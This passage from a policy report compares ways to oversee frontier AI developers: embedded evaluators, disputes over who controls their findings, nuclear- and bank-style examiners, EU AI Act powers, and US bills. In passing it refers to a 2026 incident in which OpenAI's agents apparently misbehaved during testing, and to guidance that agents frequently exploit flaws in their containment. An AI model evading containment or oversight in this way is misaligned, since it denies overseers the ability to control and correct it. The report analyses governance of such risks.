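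Keeping results secret would make developers more willing to take part, but it would leave the public with nothing to judge. Announcing only that an assessment took place could be worse than saying nothing if people took it as approval. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to set out their evidence, methods and doubts, along with any advice the company has not yet followed. The developer would have a narrow right to delete material, but could not remove findings just because they were unwelcome, and the evaluator would tell readers whether a deletion affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the changes it accepts and reasons for those it declines.

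Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators first take serious concerns to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would answer for the company's response. If that person played a finding down or lacked the power to act on it, the evaluator could go to the board or a similar body. They also want a route to government for the rare cases in which every internal route has failed, but they think it may be difficult to establish while assessments are voluntary. They don't specify how serious a concern must be before it moves up a level, which is a significant gap because evaluators and developers are likely to disagree about this in the cases that matter.

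The plan also needs people, and few organisations can do this work. A team that moves into one developer's offices may have to give up other testing and research. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to create more evaluators over time, which seems plausible, but a permanent presence at every frontier developer looks ambitious for the next year or two.

### From promise to programme

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he argued that AI progress had to slow enough for safety to keep up. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft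 expressed general support.

Later that month Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Reuters, Anthropic said at the time that it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. METR's arrangement with Anthropic followed in October.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose staff it calls "embedded assessors". The assessors can use some internal models, study some training processes and talk to some employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

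Other critics shared Mowshowitz's view that this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another. Apollo said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

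OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them statements about things they have learned informally.

These restrictions could matter a great deal if something like the summer's events happens again. An assessor who could read staff messages might have come across the concerns of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in May. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees would need the right people to be on the list already, or would need to know to ask for them. OpenAI has a point about the lack of standards, but its chief executive had already set one by promising employee-like access.

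Evaluators had also proposed their own standards. In September the AI Evaluator Forum published minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The conditions include broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of the conditions, evaluators should also disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and be paid regardless of what they find.

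### Who decides what the public reads

The condition about control of findings soon caused trouble. In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the sources said the talks covered whether to have employees observe the evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. By 8 October, according to one person familiar with the matter, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

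Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. Some caution is reasonable because a new evaluator may misread an unfamiliar system, but a right to comment would deal with that problem. A right to approve also lets Anthropic refuse approval, and a new firm hoping for more work is badly placed to object.

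OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to remove confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major deletions. Another person who has dealt with the labs told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to explain a model's risks. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. With a broad enough definition of confidential information, a developer could remove an important finding without claiming a right to approve the report.

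Amodei's first essay does not entirely avoid the problem. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, a developer could delete material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the category most likely to cause disputes, because a report that a company's monitoring doesn't work could hurt it commercially and still be what the public needs to know. The evaluator would have the right to say whether a deletion affects the conclusions, which is an important safeguard because readers would at least learn that something significant was missing.

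In the OpenAI investigation, the company had the right to delete any unpublished information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms, and it did remove some material. That right is much broader than Charnock and colleagues would allow. METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that, in deciding on drafting and deletions, they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Giving evaluators full editorial control would not remove that pressure while developers remain free to keep them out.

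### What Amodei would write into law

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, addresses that freedom. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, and his five principles for legislation. One would have developers host independent evaluators with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate and verify that they worked as the company described, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, which cites an article in The Hill. This goes further than checking that a company follows its own rules, because those rules may be weak.

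The other principles provide ways to act on the evaluators' findings. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies, or private verifiers licensed by a government to check developers against set standards, would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused.

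Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily, although its planned trial of the waiting period will last only 14 days. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights.

The proposal goes further than what Anthropic asked for earlier in the year. Its June framework would have required the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In the autumn the company gave some congressional offices a draft bill, which soon reached the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment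 in support. He said it left out some ideas, like those in Amodei's first essay, partly because they were so new that Anthropic was still working out how to turn them into law. Mowshowitz quoted this explanation on his blog, thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and objected that lobbyists circulate a bill to show what they are asking for, so Anthropic had offered Congress a weak starting point.

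Some lawmakers consider even the November proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects both a ban and a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that building it safely is possible.

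The case for a law is strong for embedded evaluators in particular. Charnock and colleagues point out that under a voluntary system, a developer that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment and lawsuits that other developers can avoid by keeping them out. A legal duty to admit evaluators would remove that advantage. It would also make it harder for a company to change the terms after a bad report, and evaluators would have less reason to soften their findings for fear of losing access.

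## The case for government examiners with a legal right to look

A law that made developers admit private evaluators could make them admit public officials too. Supporters of government examiners think it should, because a company can narrow or withdraw any access it grants. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November offered less. The evaluators could object, but walking away would have left them with no access. If examiners had a legal right to look, a developer would have to persuade a legislature or a court to reduce their access.

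Officials can also compel answers and punish concealment. When METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, they could only ask OpenAI for more. An inspector could have set a deadline, with a penalty for missing it. A company that misleads a private evaluator risks a contract dispute and bad publicity, while knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime.

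Only a state can stop a release that a company's leaders are determined to make. Miranda Bogen once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her argument that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

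A company that is legally compelled to answer can still be wrong. In early July, a subpoena would have got only OpenAI's honest but mistaken account, while the evidence was in its logs. A right to look is therefore more useful than a right to ask, and the laws and bills that people cite as models differ widely in which of these rights they give.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants and stations its own resident inspectors at them full-time, normally at least two per site. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch operators and maintenance crews, read logs and records of past faults, and sit in on meetings. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine particular subjects, such as radiation protection.

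NRC inspectors get their rights from 10 C.F.R. 50.70. A nuclear plant's owner must let them inspect its records, premises and activities, and must give them a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them, with a suggested size of 250 square feet for a site with one reactor. Once inspectors have identified themselves and followed the plant's security and safety rules, the owner must give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Amodei and Altman promised something very close to this in September, but a nuclear plant's owner cannot negotiate for inspectors to have less access.

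The regulation also forbids power plant staff from telling one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Charnock and colleagues thought surprise visits would be hard to arrange at AI developers because every visitor needs vetting and equipment. A resident inspector would already have both, and could make visits unannounced.

Resident inspectors report concerns to the plant's managers and to their own superiors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they cannot order a reactor to shut down. The NRC can fine the owner or change, suspend or revoke its licence, with immediate effect if public safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Separating inspection from enforcement would also help in overseeing AI, because an examiner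 who saw a worrying test result at a developer would not have to decide alone whether to halt a project worth billions of dollars.

### Examiners at large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 481, its examiners may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The Office keeps a resident team, led by an examiner-in-charge, at each of the largest banks to monitor it all year. The banks pay for this supervision through fees.

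Examiners report to the Comptroller, and officials normally have to keep the findings confidential. But an unusual provision in the statute lets the Comptroller publish a bank's examination report, after 90 days' notice, if the bank has not satisfied the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that ignored an examiner's findings might fear publication more than a fine, although a report on its weak points could also help an attacker.

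The examiners also look at a bank's affiliates, as far as needed to understand their effect on the bank. If an affiliate refuses to be examined, the bank can lose its charter. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, regulators can also impose fines, remove directors or officers, and order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Like nuclear inspectors, individual examiners don't issue such orders on their own authority, but bankers know that an unfavourable report can lead to them.

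Companies in both industries need permission to operate, which gives the examiners much of their influence. Frontier developers in the United States need no such licence, but Jayapal's charter plan would create one. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast, and high-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government testing facilities. A narrower law could omit the charter and penalise companies directly for refusing an inspection, as the European Union has done.

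Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners also have rules to check against. A plant has detailed operating limits and a bank has minimum levels of capital, while an examiner at an AI developer would find mostly a safety policy that the company wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore makes binding federal standards the "keystone" of its plan. ARI (2026) proposes that government examiners check each developer's compliance with the standards, and that accredited private verifiers help only once there is a strong market for them that can resist capture. Without standards, examiners could still discover a good deal, but they would often have to argue with the company about whether their findings mattered.

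### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, using powers that increase in steps.

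1. **Talking.** Before making a formal demand, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, for instance about its internal testing and safeguards.
2. **Asking for information.** Under Article 91 the Commission may request the technical documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, say what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
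3. **Examining the model.** If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may demand access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint outside experts to do the work.
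4. **Requiring changes.** Under Article 93 the Commission may require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious systemic risk. It may also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fining.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

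The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. Private evaluators lack this power to punish concealment. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the Commission has to be able to defend it.

The Act gives the Commission much less inside access. Neither article lets it station officials in a developer's offices or sit in on a training run, and it normally has to start by asking questions. Officials therefore need to know what to ask for, which would have been difficult at OpenAI in June. Research models are also harder to reach, because the duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes will often fall outside them, so the Commission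 might have had trouble examining the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### The American proposals

Several plans before Congress differ on who would examine AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026, would instead place private evaluators inside developers.

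Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), lists principles and is not yet a bill. It relies on standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat and could chair it again in the new Congress, so her principles may matter more than their present status suggests.

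Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would give the job of examiner to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, is closest to the nuclear and banking approaches to oversight. It calls for a team of federal examiners at each company developing the most advanced models.

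| Proposal | Who looks | At what | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | On request, code, training data, model weights and details of training | No deployment by developers that do not take part; fines of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private evaluators placed inside developers | Developers' safety practices; the government also receives incident reports within 72 hours | Mainly disclosure, with government action reserved for large events |
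| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent testers, and independent auditors | Whatever they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents | No release until an audit confirms that the model meets federal standards |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The model, its training, safety tests and deployment plans | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
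| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners stationed at the company | Facilities and models, while models are being built | Not clearly specified outside defence |

The unsigned framework proposes the most ambitious inspection regime. Its examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. They would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. The framework cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, a precedent discussed less often than nuclear power or banking, whose staff work inside weapons manufacturers' plants and oversee production as it happens.

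The proposal would also supply the missing rules by having NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would be modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Six months seems very short for the part on loss of control, since there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to escape control.

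The framework is vaguer about what happens when an examiner finds a problem. It promises "clear consequences", but the penalties it describes appear under the heading of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hide serious risks could be liable for resulting harm. It is unclear what a developer without a defence contract would risk by ignoring an examiner, and a company whose concealment caused no damage might face no penalty. A bill based on the framework would need to add a penalty for concealment itself, as Article 101 does, and specify who can halt a release.

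Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much clearer about enforcement. It would let the Energy Department demand model weights, so it would also create the most serious security problem of the five. The fine of at least $1 million a day comes to at least $365 million a year. That would put a small company out of business, but a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might tolerate a fine near the minimum. For a company that size, the ban on deployment is the stronger measure.

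The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. As introduced, it would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to disclose their owners, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the private evaluators were still independent of the companies. Three of the four events that count as a critical safety incident require no harm, so the government would hear about some near misses. But the post criticises the bill because the government could see a lot and still act only on large events.

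Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only weaker state laws. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. A federal law that relied on private examiners could therefore have blocked a state that wanted to go further and use public ones.

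Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with the option of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an agency without enough staff would lose its veto if it missed the deadline. The review would take place before a model's first release and after substantial modifications, so the company may already have used the model internally for months.

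None of the five proposals would obviously have caught the summer's incidents, though examiners on site would have had the best chance. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written in response to the Hugging Face attack, would have done worse. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it with a Republican colleague two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill counts only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. The Hugging Face attack met neither condition, so it would not have counted.

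Anthropic's draft bill, at the other end of the scale, would let the Commerce Department go to court only if a disaster was foreseeable and close, and threatened to cost over $1 billion or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents disclosed so far have not caused damage or deaths on that scale. The test is based on future risk rather than past harm, but a government lawyer would still have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was close.

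Weaker plans have so far had more political success. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice had become law. The comparison ended in June, before the Hugging Face attack and the elections, so it may understate what is politically possible now.

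### Power without a statute

The federal government already interferes with model releases. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed an NSA-led group to work out how developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. But according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), in the next eight weeks an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks before its wider release. De Mooy thinks companies went along with the process because resisting would probably have been worse for them.

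The White House decided not to publish the framework. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that this is little cause for concern, because there isn't much to hide yet and the reviews mainly give the government early warning of upcoming capabilities, including some it may want for its own cyber operations. If that is right, the reviews are a poor substitute for safety oversight. An agency that wants early use of a model's hacking abilities is in a different position from an inspector asking whether the model should exist in its present form.

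De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but objects that the process depends on discretion, with no published criteria, deadlines or legal basis. She recommends the approach the United States long took to encryption exports, where it published the technical thresholds at which the rules applied and kept its methods of assessment classified. Developers would know when they faced a review without learning how to pass it.

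This strengthens the case for a statute. A law that set out who may examine a company, for how long and on what grounds would limit the government as well as the companies, provided that courts enforced it. Opponents usually argue that examiners would give politicians power over private companies, and Gadinis's worry about officials whom the president can fire applies to examiners too. But the administration already has some of that power, having stopped a model for nearly three weeks without any examiners.

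### Two institutes that test by agreement

Government teams in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models since 2023 and 2024 respectively, but neither team has a legal right to any access. Britain's AISI gets deeper access than most outsiders, sometimes before release, but only because developers agree to it. Developers could withdraw that access at any time, and AISI cannot order changes to a model or delay its release.

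The American body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It made its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covering major new models before and after release. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and that a draft bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given it a basis in statute for the first time. By October 2026 NIST's centre was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be a third name for the same office.

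The United States has most of the frontier developers, but it began by spending much less than Britain on examining them. The British government gave AISI's predecessor £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in its first year, and its team was much smaller. These figures predate the events of 2026 and may have changed.

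Agreements have advantages. Britain had a working institute within months, without waiting for Parliament, and companies may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector who can fine them. Agreements also let a government test models from foreign companies, over which it might have little legal power. Their weakness is that someone else can end them. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was still unclear in October whether the unpublished American framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, AISI could lose access to American models through a decision Britain had no part in.

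### Whether governments have the experts

Critics of government oversight often say that officials could not understand what they saw. Semafor makes a similar point, saying that much more of the study and knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector. AI companies can pay engineers many times a civil servant's salary, and an examiner who cannot follow a discussion of training methods would learn little from it.

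AISI is the best answer to this. It pays its technical staff well above normal civil-service rates and has recruited from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers have repeatedly given AISI early access to their models, which they would have little reason to do if they learned nothing from its tests.

The government would also need fairly few examiners. The United States has more than 50 nuclear power sites, each with resident inspectors, but only a handful of frontier developers. A resident team of ten at each developer would require perhaps 60 people on site, plus specialists to support them. AISI already had more technical staff than that in 2025.

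In some subjects the government knows more than the companies. Knowing how weapons are built helps in judging whether a model would help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. Gottheimer reverses the usual objection, arguing that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

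American agencies have also shown that they can learn from events. On 16 October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents caused by an AI agent. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the systems meant to contain them. They also advise assessing the risks before starting a training run or test. This guidance is sensible and could become part of an examiner's rulebook, but for now it is voluntary.

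The British example is inconclusive, though. AISI has mainly tested models, often in its own research environment, while an examiner would also need the skills to judge a company's monitoring, its security and its managers' decisions. AISI's incident in July shows that expert officials make mistakes too. AISI has recruited successfully, but an inspectorate might not, because a researcher who enjoys working on unreleased models with willing partners may not want to spend years checking compliance in an office where they are unwelcome.

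Government examiners may also fall behind. AP quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, as saying that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Company staff and private evaluators face the same problem, but government hiring and budgets usually move more slowly than theirs.

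A government with the legal right to inspect a model can bring in outside experts to help. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Cantwell's framework would use both government and outside testers and require developers to give them the access they need. An outside expert working under an official's authority could insist on seeing the logs, which METR's staff could not do at OpenAI, and could return without the developer's approval.

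## The case for keeping model secrets out of government hands

A government examiner who can demand a developer's logs has to protect that information from spies, and the examiner's superiors have to resist using it for political ends. Some people doubt that a government could do either, or that its officials would understand the information they collected. Few of these critics want developers to go unchecked, and most would have a private body do the checking while the government supervises that body and sees little of the confidential information.

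### One target instead of several

A spy who wants every frontier developer's secrets now has to break into each company separately. If an agency held copies of all those secrets, one break-in would be enough. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the NSA, and two co-authors write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with access to unreleased models from every lab would become one of "the world's highest-value espionage targets".

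Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of losing their secrets in a given year, and the break-ins are unrelated. The chance that all five lose their secrets in the same year is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose an agency with better security holds copies from all five and has a 5 percent chance of a breach. The chance that everything leaks in one year rises to about 1 in 20. Each company's chance of losing its secrets also rises, from 10 percent to 14.5 percent, because they can now be stolen from either the company or the agency.

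An agency could also learn things that no single developer knows, such as which company is ahead and which security weaknesses several companies share. A spy who stole that information could use it against all of them.

This argument is strongest against plans to collect copies, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which would let the Energy Department demand model weights. It is much weaker against letting an examiner read documents at the company and take nothing away. It also depends on how often governments leak compared with companies. Nguyen and his co-authors see a danger in too much caution as well, because if nobody examines a sensitive capability, the United States could first learn of it from an adversary.

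### What officials could do with their access

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against government access on the grounds that officials could abuse their power for political ends. Its main example is the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, for which it says the administration gave hardly any reason. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has since said that the government would probably use them again against a company that did not "cooperate". Cato also objects that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack while planning to act against AI companies if it decides that ideological bias in their products deceives consumers.

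Cato argues that no specific statute limits these powers, so officials can call a model dangerous without meeting set criteria or publishing their reasons, and the company has nothing to challenge in court. A president could punish a developer because its model seemed "too woke" and cite safety as the reason. Cato considers this a threat to free speech, since people use AI for many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects.

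Cato writes mainly about the power to block models, but access to a company's secrets could make that power easier to abuse. An official who can read internal messages, test results and incident records will probably find some failing at every developer, and can then choose whose failings to pursue. Demanding records can be a punishment in itself, because answering takes up lawyers' and engineers' time. Employees might also stop writing down their worries if they thought a hostile official could read them, and an honest overseer would then lose some of the best evidence.

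Still, secrecy would probably not have protected the company, since according to Cato the government did not have to prove anything about Anthropic's models. Cato proposes defining and limiting the government's role, and a law could do that while still allowing examiners inside AI firms.

### More information than officials can interpret

Most of the computing power needed to study frontier AI is in private hands, and most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that companies own nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

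Britain's AISI shows that a government can hire some of these researchers, but it might still receive more material than they could read. Even the specialists at METR and Redwood needed AI agents to get through the records of a single incident. An agency that collected similar records from every developer would take a long time to understand them. After a disaster, a company could truthfully say that it had told the government everything, even if the agency had not yet understood the records.

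There is also no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Nguyen and his co-authors point out that tests become outdated as models improve, that published results often leave out how uncertain they are, and that a certificate means little once the system has changed. Private verifiers would face the same problems, though they might be able to change their methods faster. Hatheway, who does not want to leave the job to industry, proposes a network of research institutes, at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and funding that does not come from the companies they test.

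### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed a system she calls regulatory markets. The government would set the safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and every AI developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would hold them accountable for the results. Officials would know who the regulators are and how they work but wouldn't need to see the models.

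Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which developers who take part get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five licensed private verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The stricter FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire verifiers, who would report to federal overseers.

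Supporters disagree about what the verifiers should examine. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom says verification means testing the product, as in a crash test, not checking whether a lab kept its word. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that regulation should often focus on a developer's procedures and activities, such as how it protects secret methods and watches for insider sabotage. The OpenAI incident supports their view, because examining the finished product would not have revealed the staff's decision to let the tests continue.

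An August 2026 essay in Fortune defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are safe, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. But a government agency makes the final decision in both industries, so these examples support public examiners at least as well as they support the bill. The essay's other example, financial audits, is closer to what the bill proposes, since companies normally pay their auditors.

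The main objection to regulatory markets, made in the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. A verifier that failed a model could lose the client to a more lenient rival, so competition might lower standards. Nguyen and his co-authors compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling investments paid the agencies that rated those investments.

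Supporters can reply that the state could take away a lenient verifier's licence, assign verifiers to developers, or pay verifiers from a common fund. But the state would still have to notice any leniency. AI disasters are rare, so a careless verifier could have as clean a record as a strict one for years. Officials would need to recheck some of the verifiers' work, which would mean seeing some of the secrets.

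### An industry body like FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The American brokerage industry funds FINRA, which regulates brokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for releasing a model in the United States.

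The White House was considering something similar, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wallstreetcn's summary of that report, *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, adds that the body would answer to the SEC and that the plan followed complaints from Silicon Valley leaders about arbitrary government curbs on new models. Published rules from an industry body would be easier to accept than unexplained orders. But if Gadinis is right that the president now controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, the SEC would itself answer to the White House.

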